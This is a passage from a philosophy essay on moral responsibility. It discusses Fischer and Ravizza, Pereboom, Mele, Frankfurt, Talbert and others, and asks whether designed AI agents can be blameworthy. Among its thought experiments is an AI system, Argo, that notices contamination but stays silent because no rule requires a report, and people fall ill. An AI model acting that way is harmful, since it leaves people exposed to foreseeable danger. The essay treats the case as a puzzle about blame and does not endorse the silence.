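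A desire takes up a moral reason only if it connects with the reason itself, not just with something that usually accompanies it. We can check this by separating the two, as when Mr Paley forgets the promise. Sylvia's desire isn't quite a response to the promise itself either, but it connects with part of why the promise matters, which is that someone is relying on her.

### Whether a general wish to do right is a fetish

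Dermot is the only one of the four whose conduct follows his own judgement in every row. This is an advantage, because people's motives usually change when they change their minds about what is right, and a theory of moral motivation has to explain why. Sympathy and a wish for approval can't explain it very well, since they may still lead someone to act the same way after the judgement has changed. A general wish to do right could explain it easily, but Michael Smith thinks this is the wrong explanation of how good people act.

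*Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) sets out Smith's argument with the example of a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for them. Smith is a Humean about action, but he also thinks that a moral judgement brings a matching desire with it unless the person is irrational in some way. He thinks philosophers who deny this link between judgement and desire can explain the voter's new desire only by a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

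Smith objects that such a person would care about the wrong thing. He imagines a man who can save either his wife or a stranger and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right. A good husband would want to save her for her own sake. Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care about nothing for its own sake except doing what is right, not even justice or the welfare of the people one loves.

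Lillehammer replies with the example of a woman who has grown tired of her husband and is tempted to have an affair with someone charming she meets at a party. She knows it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but for the time being she doesn't care about them. Her general wish to do right keeps her faithful, and it would be odd to hold that wish against her. Lillehammer also describes a father who discovers his son is a murderer and goes to the police, knowing his son will be executed. We would hardly think better of the father if he had wanted to send his son to his death for its own sake.

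The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports further replies from David Copp and Sigrun Svavarsdottir. Copp suggests that a good person might simply be disposed to want whatever she judges to be right, without a separate underlying desire to do right. Svavarsdottir allows for a general desire to be moral, but points out that someone who has it can care about other things as well. For example, a woman may begin to help a person because she wants to be moral, and later want to help that person for its own sake.

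These replies work best for people who usually care about others and need the general wish only when their affection fails. Dermot relies on that wish every Saturday, and Mr Paley might reasonably prefer Sylvia's company. But Smith's charge is about how admirable a motive is, not about reactivity, which is whether an agent can act on the reasons it recognises. Even the husband in Smith's example saves his wife for a reason he recognises. Even if Dermot's motive is a fetish, it lets him keep his promises, and he is as responsible as Sylvia is for keeping or breaking them.

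### The Weather Watchers

If many different desires can play the same role, the remaining case is an agent that has none. Galen Strawson described something close to this in *Mental Reality*. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and beliefs, but they cannot move and are not disposed to behave in any way.

Strawson thinks the Weather Watchers have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains that he connects desire with pleasure, so a creature that would enjoy rain and be disappointed by sunshine wants it to rain. On the more common view, which defines desire by the disposition to act, the Weather Watchers have no desires. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story refutes the common view.

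Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson with more familiar examples. I may sincerely want a close friend's theory about a strange substance on a distant planet to be true, even though nothing I could do would make it true. Someone could object that I *would* act if I thought it would help. Milligan answers that we can't stretch the conditions for having a disposition indefinitely. Otherwise a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if it first became a person.

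We can accept all of this and still conclude that Weather Watchers aren't reactive to moral reasons. Suppose a Weather Watcher sees a walker heading into a thunderstorm. It understands why somebody should warn her, and it hopes she will turn back. But it isn't reactive to this reason, because there is no scenario in which a creature of its kind gives a warning. It differs from a paralysed man, whom Milligan counts as an agent because he is still disposed to try. Wanting in Strawson's sense is therefore not enough for reactivity, which requires a desire in the sense of a state that disposes the agent to act.

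However, the story excludes only outward behaviour. If the Weather Watcher noticed that it was enjoying the thought of the walker getting soaked, and could turn its attention elsewhere because the enjoyment was cruel, it would be reactive to reasons in its thinking. It might be responsible for what it chose to dwell on, but it could never be responsible for failing to warn anyone.

The agent with no desires at all is in a worse position, since nothing disposes it even to direct its own thoughts. It fails the test until it acquires a desire. If Nagel or the Kantians are right, its judgement that it ought to report the rail might move it to do so, but it would then have acquired a desire to report it.

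### Whether self-interest is enough

Most agents who lack a moral desire still want something. Suppose that Alice cares only about her own advantage, which for her includes her neighbours' approval. She has promised to help Mr Paley, but he has forgotten the promise and nobody else knows of it. She still judges that the promise is a sufficient reason to help him, but she takes a $400 job instead. For Fischer and Ravizza, weak reactivity to a non-moral reason is enough. Alice meets this condition because she would have turned the job down if somebody had offered her $600 to work elsewhere.

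There is a good case for counting Alice as reactive. She knew what she owed Mr Paley and put herself first, which people typically resent. If pure self-interest made an agent unreactive, a completely selfish person would have an excuse that a slightly selfish one lacked. Unlike Marcia, Alice also has no trouble carrying out her plans.

But the $600 offer shows only that Alice can change her plans for money, not that she could have kept the promise because she had made it. This would follow if reactivity were "all of a piece", but that claim is disputed, and without it, it is much less clear that Alice is responsible. In his lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Michael Smith requires more than weak reactivity for holding people responsible. They must have enough self-control to obey the moral prohibition in question when they aren't already inclined to. Alice can control herself by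 picturing the neighbours' faces if they might find out, but it is hard to see what she could picture when nobody will ever know.

If Nagel is right that judgements can produce new desires, Alice's judgement that she ought to help Mr Paley could have made her want to help him, and she could have acted on the promise after all. Sinhababu defends a stronger form of the Humean theory, on which reasoning can give people a new desire only if it starts from a desire they already have. On this view, Alice's reasoning could lead her to want only things that serve her own advantage, and keeping a secret promise at a cost of $400 doesn't serve it.

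If Sinhababu is right, we could replace weak reactivity with a requirement that the agent have some desire that could lead them to act on moral reasons. Alice would fail this test and Sylvia would pass, so we would have to excuse Alice whenever nobody was looking and blame Sylvia, who does care about people, for letting Mr Paley down on the day he was rude to her. That seems unfair to Sylvia, which is some reason to keep weak reactivity, even though it doesn't explain how Alice could have kept the promise for its own sake.

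## Whether installed or designed motives can be the agent's own

Suppose a surgeon secretly alters Sylvia's brain on Friday night. On Saturday morning she reasons clearly but has no sympathy for anyone, so she takes the $400 job and leaves Mr Paley to deal with his boxes alone. She may still pass the test of recognising and acting on reasons, since she knows the promise counts against taking the job and, like Alice, would turn the job down for better pay elsewhere. But if Mr Paley found out about the surgeon, he would probably stop resenting her.

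Fischer and Ravizza can explain why, because they hold that guidance control requires the mechanism to be the agent's own, and Sylvia's reasoning that morning seems more the surgeon's than hers. This requirement matters for any agent with unusual desires, because somebody may have given the agent those desires.

### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

On their account, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which means coming to see herself in a certain way. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, repeats the three conditions that he and Ravizza set:

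- *Source*: the agent sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and acts make a difference in the world.
- *Fair target*: she accepts that she is a fair target of resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes because of how she acts in certain contexts.
- *Evidence*: she bases both of these views, in an appropriate way, on the evidence.

People usually come to meet these conditions gradually, through what Fischer calls moral education. A boy pushes his sister, sees her fall, and finds that his parents are angry with him. After enough episodes like this, he comes to believe that his choices have effects and that other people may fairly react to them. He has then made certain kinds of mechanism his own, including ordinary deliberation, without needing to have chosen his temperament or approved of each of his desires.

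The account can therefore excuse Sylvia without excusing everyone whose parents shaped their character. She took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation long ago, but not for the process that the surgeon installed, which she doesn't know about. The surgeon could also implant the beliefs about being a source and a fair target. Fischer and Ravizza foresaw this and rely on the evidence condition to rule it out, because an implanted belief isn't based on evidence in the right way. Fischer admits that this part of the theory needs much more development.

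Sylvia could eventually own the new mechanism. If she learns about the operation and spends ten years seeing how her coldness affects people, she will have as much evidence about herself as anyone has. She could then be responsible for what she does with the mechanism, though not for what she did on the first Saturday. The indifferent person on the staircase has a stronger claim to ownership from the start, because she has always been indifferent and grew up seeing the effects of her choices.

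Alfred Mele's example of Phil raises a problem for the fair-target condition. Phil seems responsible by any ordinary standard, but a persuasive philosopher has convinced him that nobody is a fit target of resentment or gratitude. He therefore fails the condition and isn't responsible on this account, which makes it too easy to escape blame by changing one's mind about philosophy. Fischer says he is willing to consider dropping the condition and keeping the other two. They would still exclude a sailor who knows his rudder is broken, since he doesn't think his steering makes a difference. An agent that had never thought about whether resentment was fair could own its mechanism on this version, as long as it had good evidence that its choices had effects.

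### A chip that prevents weakness of will

It is less clear whether an installed mechanism is the agent's own when the agent knowingly adopts it. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (akrasia is acting against one's better judgement), argues that taking responsibility for a responsive mechanism is not enough for guidance control. Ovenden's counterexample is an agent who has taken responsibility for a suitably responsive mechanism and acts from it intentionally, but who intuitively doesn't guide the action.

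In one such case, Thomas, who once stayed at home to watch a film when he had promised to go to the airport, has a chip fitted in his brain. Whenever he is about to act against his judgement, the chip makes him act on it instead. He asked for the chip, has known for years what it does, and accepts praise and blame for the results. One evening he judges that he ought to fetch his friend from the airport, decides to stay on the sofa anyway, and finds himself intentionally driving there. The process responds to reasons, because the chip follows his judgement, and Thomas has taken responsibility for it. Even so, we may be inclined to attribute the trip to the chip rather than to him.

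Fischer and Ravizza might compare the chip to an alarm clock, which people use to make themselves do what they think best. But someone who hears an alarm still has to get up, whereas the chip takes over after Thomas has given up. We could credit him with having the chip fitted, but that was an earlier, separate act.

If the objection works, ownership requires more than a well-founded view of oneself. But the objection depends on Thomas having two sources of action, one of which overrules the other. Something in the task-only assistant also makes it follow its rules, but it never acts in any other way, so it has no separate inclination, such as one to stay on the sofa, for the rules to overrule.

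### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion, that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. Caruso (2014) explains that Pereboom means responsibility in the "basic desert" sense, in which an agent deserves blame just for knowingly doing wrong, not because blaming him would do any good.

In each of Pereboom's four cases, Professor Plum kills White for personal advantage. Only the origin of Plum's selfish reasoning changes.

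| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| Button | Just before he deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill |
| Programming | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically often, but not always |
| Upbringing | The training practices of his community made him reason this way |
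| Ordinary life | He is a normal person in a deterministic world |

Plum's reasoning responds to reasons in every case. He sometimes controls his behaviour for moral reasons, and he doesn't act on an irresistible desire. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the button case. He then challenges his opponents to find a relevant difference between any case and the next. If there is none, Plum isn't responsible in ordinary life either.

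The programming case most resembles a designed agent, so it is relevant here regardless of whether determinism is true. Fischer suggests Plum is responsible in that case but not in the button case, because pressing the button replaces Plum's own mechanism with another. The neuroscientists who programme him at birth give him some initial dispositions and then leave him alone, and he grows up to take responsibility for his own practical reasoning. Everyone begins with dispositions they didn't choose, and responsibility is about "how one plays the cards that are dealt one".

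Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that Plum owns his mechanism in the button case too. Outside events often briefly affect how people reason. A man may behave badly after hearing that his football team has lost, and a bad smell can make people judge others more harshly. We still regard their reasoning as their own. Fischer therefore has to explain why a momentary influence removes ownership when it comes from a button but not when it comes from a football result.

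Pereboom also adds details to show that Plum could resist. He imagines that it takes exactly 15 "egoistic strength units" to make Plum decide to kill White, and that the neuroscientists' equipment can produce no more than 15. If Plum had just received a larger pay rise than he expected, it would have taken 16, and he would have let White live. This is an odd example of responding to reasons, because a pay rise may improve Plum's mood but is hardly a reason to spare White. However, Pereboom also stipulates that Plum would have refrained in some situations where his reasons were different, which is enough for weak reactivity.

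The football result affects the man through something he knows and cares about, and the button does not. This may be the relevant difference, but a bad smell also bypasses what he knows and cares about. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, proposes that manipulation changes which causal process takes place. Because the process passes through somebody else's intervention, it is no longer an exercise of Plum's own intentional agency. This would distinguish the button from the smell, and it would not obviously apply to designers who finish their work before the agent starts to deliberate. But it implies that Plum doesn't kill White intentionally, which is hard to believe when he has weighed up the advantages and decided to do it.

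Fischer also finds it plausible that Plum is responsible in the button case, if the neuroscientists gave him only a strong urge, but much less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer, so Fischer is not committed to excusing him. Michael McKenna goes further and rejects Pereboom's judgement about the case. Pereboom's comparison with everyday influences seems to weaken Fischer's distinction between the button and the programming. But it doesn't help to show that Plum is excused in the programming case, because if the button leaves ownership intact, programming him at birth and leaving him alone presumably does too.

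### A goddess with a plan

Mele's zygote argument removes the distraction of the button. In a passage quoted by Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote in a woman called Mary. Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years' time. Because the world is deterministic and she knows its state and its laws, she can work out that this exact zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie deliberates well, has excellent self-control and acts on his own judgement. Nobody ever interferes with him after the zygote exists. The argument then goes:

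1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, Ernie's zygote came about in a way that doesn't differ significantly from the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Mele does not accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the claim that Ernie isn't responsible.

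Fischer replies by starting with an ordinary case and changing it until the parents are doing much the same as Diana. John and Mary use contraception, but it fails, and they have a son, Ernie. When Ernie does something 30 years later, it surely doesn't matter to his responsibility that his parents hadn't wanted a child. It wouldn't matter either if they had wanted one, or had hoped for a particular kind of child. Fischer thinks it still wouldn't matter if they had conceived him at that precise moment because they believed, and intended, that he would perform this very act 30 years later.

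In another version, a robot in a fertility clinic implants the zygote after a random-number generator selects Mary. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana and changes nothing else. Ernie's body, upbringing and deliberation are the same in both cases, so Fischer finds it hard to see how Ernie's responsibility could differ.

Fischer concludes that the zygote argument leads to a stalemate. It may show that Ernie is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, but it gives no reason to start by assuming that Ernie is excused rather than that ordinary people are responsible. He makes the same objection about Plum. In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) examines four readings of Mele's argument and concludes that none threatens the view that determinism and responsibility are compatible.

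People may be reluctant to blame Ernie partly because there is somebody else to blame. If Ernie's act is a theft, Diana planned it, and she is at least as guilty as he is. But two people can be fully responsible for the same crime. When a gang leader plans a burglary and picks a man who is sure to agree, the leader's guilt doesn't reduce the burglar's. A machine's makers may likewise deserve blame for what it does, but that doesn't settle whether the machine also deserves blame.

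### Machines with preset beliefs and desires

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design excuses a machine just as covert manipulation excuses a person. A machine may choose what to do, but its designers determined in advance the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it lacks the control that responsibility requires. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue similarly.

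People also design companies and decide what they are for, so the argument might also excuse companies. Courtenage answers that a company's decisions depend on those of its human members, who have free agency of their own, whereas a machine has no such members. Courtenage allows one exception for machines. A design might be so abstract and high-level that its influence falls below some threshold, leaving the machine free enough to be responsible.

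The comparison with manipulation is weaker than it looks. By Courtenage's own account, coercion and manipulation excuse people because they make them choose something they would not have freely chosen. The surgeon did this to Sylvia, who would otherwise have helped Mr Paley. But without its design, the task-only assistant would not exist to choose anything else. Its makers gave it a starting point, as the neuroscientists did for Plum in the programming case, rather than overruling a will it already had.

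Designers also tend to know much less than Diana. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, point out that the programmers of a learning system do not know which rules it follows when it makes decisions. Such a system might therefore count as weakly designed, though it is unclear how to measure the strength of a design. The task-only assistant's single basic desire leaves many decisions open, but it also motivates everything the assistant does, whereas a person whose parents made her love the violin has many other motives.

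Gudmunsen also thinks that designed systems generally can't be responsible, because they lack autonomy, but accepts that certain kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. The difficulty is making a system that is both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Gudmunsen's preferred solution is to let artificial agents evolve, using methods from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in artificial systems.

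If an agent's moral views evolved, no designer would have selected them, but the agent wouldn't have chosen them either. If Fischer is right that swapping Diana for a robot makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility, swapping a designer for an evolutionary process should make no difference to a machine's, provided that the result is the same. Gudmunsen's proposal would be more persuasive if evolution produced a different kind of agent, for instance one that could question what it had started with. But then this ability, rather than its evolutionary origin, would make the agent responsible, and a designer might be able to build it directly.

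### Seeing an act as one's own

Even if design doesn't rule out ownership, a designed agent must still meet the conditions for it. The source condition requires the agent to see *itself* as the source of its behaviour, which may be difficult. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller understand the control needed for responsibility as responsiveness to reasons, so they argue that AI systems could in principle have it. They think the main obstacle is that responsible agents must be aware of their own actions.

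They use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which someone asks a man why he is ringing a bell, and he replies that he didn't know he was. He wasn't ringing it intentionally, because he was not aware of himself as the person doing it. This awareness needs a first-person, or *de se*, representation, which is roughly the sort of thought people express with the word "I".

An agent can have accurate information about itself without realising that it is the one described. Suppose an AI system reads in a log that process 14 is deleting patients' records. It may know everything else about process 14, including that somebody should stop it, but unless it realises "I am process 14", it won't see that it could stop the deletions by changing what it is doing.

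The agent need not think about itself all the time. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that awareness can be dispositional, as when an absent-minded driver gets home safely because information about the road is available to him and guides what he does. They leave open whether first-person representation requires consciousness. They conclude that the answer depends on which theory of first-person representation is correct, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory one. Many philosophers assume that it does require consciousness, and this may be the real reason people resist the idea of a responsible machine.

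This obstacle doesn't depend on which desires an agent has. Giving a machine a basic desire for other people's good wouldn't make it responsible if it can't represent itself in the right way. Nor does lacking that desire prevent a machine with this ability from recognizing that it was the one who deleted the records.

The evidence condition raises a different difficulty, because makers could train a system to state that it is the source of its acts and a fair target of blame. If that training is the only basis for its view of itself, the system is in the same position as Sylvia would be if the surgeon had implanted her beliefs. But parents also tell their children that they are to blame for things before the children understand why, and the children then find out for themselves that their choices have effects. A designed agent could learn this too if it tracked the effects of its choices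 and would revise its view of itself when the evidence changed.

### Willing servants

A designed agent might meet all these conditions and still seem to lack independence. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers future AI systems that matter morally for their own sake and whose only desire is to serve people. They enjoy serving, nobody forces them to, and they never do anything morally wrong. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

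Part of the argument is that if an AI servant cooks only because a human wants to eat and cleans only because a human wants a clean room, its desires depend entirely on someone else's. Bales compares such a servant to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The rest of the argument is that the servants' makers created them as tools for somebody else's purposes. Bales doesn't think that design always impairs autonomy, and doubts that people would be less autonomous if a god had designed them. Makers could preserve a being's autonomy by choosing its goals with its own flourishing in mind and leaving it plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue them.

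Even if Bales is right that the servant's autonomy is impaired, the servant may still be responsible for what it does. Suppose Hill's deferential wife lies in court because her husband asks her to, and an innocent man goes to prison. She may be the victim of a bad marriage, and perhaps she deserves less blame than her husband. But the prisoner can reasonably resent her if she knew what the lie would do to him and could have refused. Her lack of independence mainly concerns what other people have done to her, while her accountability concerns how she treated the prisoner.

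Some ways of impairing autonomy seem to remove responsibility. Bales discusses Mele's example of Beth, a relaxed graduate student whose dean has her hypnotised so that she becomes as industrious as her colleague Ann. If Beth lets down a friend the next morning because she now cares only about work, she has an excuse that Ann would not have. But her excuse is that the dean replaced her own way of deciding what to do, which has not happened to a willing servant.

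Bales's servants do nothing wrong, so we need a different example to ask whether such a servant could be blamed. Suppose a servant obeys an order to forge a prescription. If it cannot recognise the danger to the patient as a reason to refuse, this failure of receptivity may excuse it. If it does recognise the danger, and sees on good evidence that it is the one doing the forging, its servitude alone doesn't excuse it under Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The servant may have wronged the patient even if its makers wronged it by creating it.

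### One agent raised, another built

Ilse grew up in a closed community whose teachers wanted reliable workers. They praised her for completing tasks and discouraged every other interest. Her only basic desire as an adult is to finish assigned work within the rules. Argo is an AI system with the same basic desire, which its makers built into it. Suppose both recognise the same reasons, would act on them in the same situations, and can think of themselves in the first person.

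Two agents work on the night desks of different water companies. One night each notices a reading that suggests wells outside the company's area are contaminated. Both realise that people could fall ill, and both see this as a reason to warn them. But no rule requires a report, and making one would delay the assigned work. Neither agent reports the reading, and several people become ill.

A theory that looks only at what the agents are like now has to give the same verdict on both. To treat them differently, it must say that an agent's history matters in its own right. It must also name something in Argo's history that is missing from Ilse's, and explain why this makes it unfair to blame Argo. There are several candidates:

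| Proposed difference | Does it separate Argo from Ilse? |
|---|---|
| Somebody planned the agent's desire | No. Ilse's teachers planned hers |
| The planners had more precise control | Perhaps, but a strict enough upbringing would then excuse Ilse too |
| The agent had its desire from the beginning | Yes, but people are also born with dispositions that they didn't choose |
| The planners suppressed other desires that the agent already had | Yes, but this gives Ilse the excuse, if she used to love painting |
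| The agent has not had time to learn what its choices do and how people react to them | Only if Argo is new |

Courtenage's view relies mostly on the fact that someone planned the agent's motives, and did so precisely. If that is what matters, manipulation and upbringing differ in degree, and some people will fall on the same side of the line as machines. Courtenage could accept this. We do make allowances for people who grew up in cults, and Pereboom's upbringing case relies on the same thought. But then we would excuse a machine because of how much control its makers had, not because it is a machine.

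The last difference in the table has the best explanation of why it matters, and Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports it. If Argo's makers switched it on that afternoon, it has had no chance to learn from experience that its silence can hurt people or that they hold it to account. Blaming it would be like blaming Sylvia on the morning after her operation. If Argo has worked at the desk for five years and has learned from the results of its decisions, it has had roughly the same chance to learn as Ilse, and the theory gives no reason to excuse one and blame the other.

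This answer has an awkward consequence for agents that people can copy. Suppose that engineers copy Argo after five years and switch on the copy at another water company, where it ignores a similar reading on its first night. The copy has the same beliefs about itself as the original and the same apparent memories to support them. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the copy has inherited the evidence, but then an agent can own a mechanism without going through the process of taking responsibility for it. Or they could require the process, but then they would excuse the copy and blame the original for doing the same thing for the same reasons.

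## Theories that judge the agent's desires directly

Fischer and Ravizza judge an agent's responsibility by how its reasoning works and whether that reasoning is its own. Other philosophers look first at what the agent wants or cares about. If their theories reached the same verdicts, we could be more confident in the results so far. The theories largely agree about the man with no wish to survive but disagree sharply about the indifferent person.

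### Wanting to be moved by one's own desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition if it is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. For example, a man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to guide what he does. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients. This second-order desire is not a volition if he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

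Frankfurt calls an agent with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may be intelligent and deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and struggles against it. The wanton addict never considers whether he wants it to move him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug even though he can't resist it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him. Frankfurt also thinks that responsible people act of their own free will, which a wanton doesn't seem to do in Frankfurt's sense,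 though he doesn't say outright that wantons aren't responsible.

The theory therefore requires a desire about one's desires, but that desire can have almost any content. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions need not involve moral judgement and that people may form them capriciously. The indifferent person is responsible for not reporting the loose handrail if she is content to be moved by money and comfort, but if she has no preference about what moves her, she is a wanton and apparently has an excuse. This is hard to accept, because the stranger who fell has much the same complaint against her either way. Frankfurt could reply that few adults lack such preferences. He points out that some people who want to be kind are kind without thinking about it, so she too may have a preference she has never put into words.

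Gary Watson asked why second-order desires should have special authority. People can feel alienated from these desires too, and if a third-order desire has to settle the matter, we can ask the same question about it. Frankfurt's original answer was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later required the commitment to be active and wholehearted, which rules out an addict who has given up struggling.

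Even a wholehearted commitment may have a suspicious origin. The task-only assistant might want to keep being moved by its desire to finish assigned work, because otherwise the work wouldn't get done. This would be a second-order volition, but the assistant would have it only because of the desire it was endorsing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about a willing addict whose drug use has caused his willingness. Frankfurt replies that origins don't matter, and that even someone given an entirely new character by a manipulator is responsible for acting on it. On his view, if Sylvia wholeheartedly embraced her coldness on the morning after the surgeon altered her brain, she would be responsible for abandoning Mr Paley. Fischer and Ravizza's view that she is excused seems more plausible.

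### Caring about something

Another group of theories, including those of Shoemaker and Agnieszka Jaworska, requires lasting concerns. A father's concern for his daughter qualifies, unlike a sudden craving for crisps, because it lasts for years and gives rise to many of his other desires. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) explain that on Shoemaker's view the desire that moves a person must ultimately depend on her "nexus of cares". They treat this view and Frankfurt's as versions of the same idea, that people are responsible for what comes from their real selves.

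Under these theories, the agent has to care about something, but not necessarily about people. The indifferent person is responsible because she cares about her comfort and kept quiet to save herself five minutes. It doesn't matter whether she has ever thought about her own desires.

Carelessness is a problem for this view. A host who forgets to salt an icy path before a party is to blame if a guest slips, but forgetting doesn't obviously express anything he cares about. A defender could reply that what people remember usually depends on what matters to them, so forgetting shows that he didn't care enough about his guests. This reply is convincing if he forgets every winter, but less so if he is a devoted host who forgets once. The man with no wish to survive is more like the devoted host, since he does care about people and was only in a hurry.

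It is also unclear whether the task-only assistant cares about its work. It may, since its desire to finish the work lasts and gives rise to all its other desires. But if caring also involves feeling glad when things go well and upset when they don't, an assistant without feelings cares about nothing. Even if the assistant does care, in Shoemaker's later scheme caring establishes only attributability, so it doesn't show that resentment is fitting.

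### Good will and moral indifference

Unlike these theories, Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) specifies what the agent has to want. Good will consists of basic desires for the right ends, understood in the right way. People deserve praise for a good act only if good will moved them to do it. Someone who lacks these desires can still deserve blame, either for acting from ill will or for moral indifference.

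Arpaly and Schroeder discuss Huck Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he thinks of Jim as somebody's property and wants people to respect property. They think Huck deserves praise if he is moved by a desire for everybody to be treated with respect. If he only wanted never to hand over a friend, he would not deserve praise, since he would also protect a friend who was about to do something dreadful. He might even deserve blame for his indifference to what the friend would do.

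On this theory, the indifferent person is to blame for the stranger's fall because she didn't care. If she had reported the rail for a $500 reward, she would have deserved no praise. If the task-only assistant reported the rail because a rule required it, it would deserve no praise either, but it might deserve blame for keeping quiet. The man with no wish to survive has good will. At worst, he cared slightly too little about other people's safety when he was in a hurry.

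A cat also has no desire for the right or the good, and nobody blames it for moral indifference. The theory needs a way to distinguish a cat from a callous person. Semler notes that Arpaly's earlier work is about how much praise or blame agents deserve for particular acts, and doesn't directly address which beings can deserve any. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept a separate account of what makes something a moral agent. But if that account required receptivity to moral reasons, it might excuse the indifferent person before anyone considered her desires.

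Addiction raises a different problem. Arpaly and Schroeder compare two parents who leave their infants in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Most people would think somewhat less badly of the addict. Yet an addict's desire for the drug can grow without limit, so on this theory she seems to be a model of a bad agent. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that she wants the drug less than her behaviour suggests, because she acts partly from habit and her cravings are out of proportion to her desire.

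A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it is habitual, and that cravings may simply be what strong desires produce when unsatisfied. It suggests that we excuse the addict because her desire overwhelmed her self-control, but not the football fan, who failed to exercise his. If so, blame depends on what agents can control as well as what they want, and we would have to ask whether the indifferent person could have made herself report the rail.

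### Blaming someone who cannot see the reason

Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, denies that blame requires control. He thinks that when blame is appropriate, it is generally because of what the person is like mentally, which the person doesn't control. He once analysed blame as a change in one's relationship with someone, but now thinks that people use the word for too many different reactions, and that we should ask of each reaction what would make it appropriate. If I find out that a friend has been mocking me for years, I have a reason to stop confiding in him whether or not he could have been a different sort of person.

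Matthew Talbert argues that resentment can be appropriate even if the wrongdoer can't recognise moral reasons. A psychopath who can't see other people's interests as reasons can still weigh other kinds of reasons, and if he knowingly hurts you to get what he wants, his act expresses the judgement that your pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this is enough to make resentment fitting, whether or not the psychopath has any particular moral desire.

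Talbert's argument would also imply that Tony is responsible for slapping you, despite his blindness to your pain. If he is responsible, Todd and Tognazzini are wrong to require receptivity to the actual reason.

Dana Nelkin objects that failing to respect someone isn't the same as disrespecting them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge only that things are tasty and that certain acts would let it eat them. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter. But Watson thinks it is too simple to be malicious, so he calls it ferocious instead. Talbert replies that psychopaths reason about far more than Psychlops does, live among other people and can oppose someone's aims just because they are that person's aims.

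Nelkin also imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. She argues that he isn't kind, because he doesn't do anything for their sake, and infers that a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel. Talbert answers that people can still appreciate a favor from a stranger who says "it was my pleasure" and means it. Something close to gratitude seems to fit the friendly psychopath, so something close to resentment may fit the one who enjoys causing pain.

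Talbert's most persuasive argument compares two people who knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether you have a moral claim against them. One could have recognised such a claim, but the other, a psychopath, could not. Talbert doubts that this ability makes only the first person a fitting target of resentment, since she didn't use it. If resentment were fitting only towards wrongdoers who understood your claim and rejected it, neither person would be a fitting target.

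Talbert's comparison shows that an unused ability doesn't make an act more contemptuous. But Nelkin could reply that responsibility requires a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which the first person had and the psychopath did not. The comparison doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant.

The task-only assistant is somewhere between Psychlops and a psychopath. It has only one basic desire, but it can follow complicated instructions and predict that somebody will fall. If the breadth of its reasoning is what matters, it is more like a psychopath, and Talbert's argument applies to it. If malice requires the ability to set oneself against others, it may be more like Psychlops, because it has nothing against the stranger.

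### JoJo, the dictator's son

Susan Wolf's best-known example challenges theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their deepest selves. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator called Jo the First, grows up watching his father work and comes to share his values. As an adult, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. On reflection, he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person. He therefore meets Frankfurt's conditions, and probably those of the caring theories too. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

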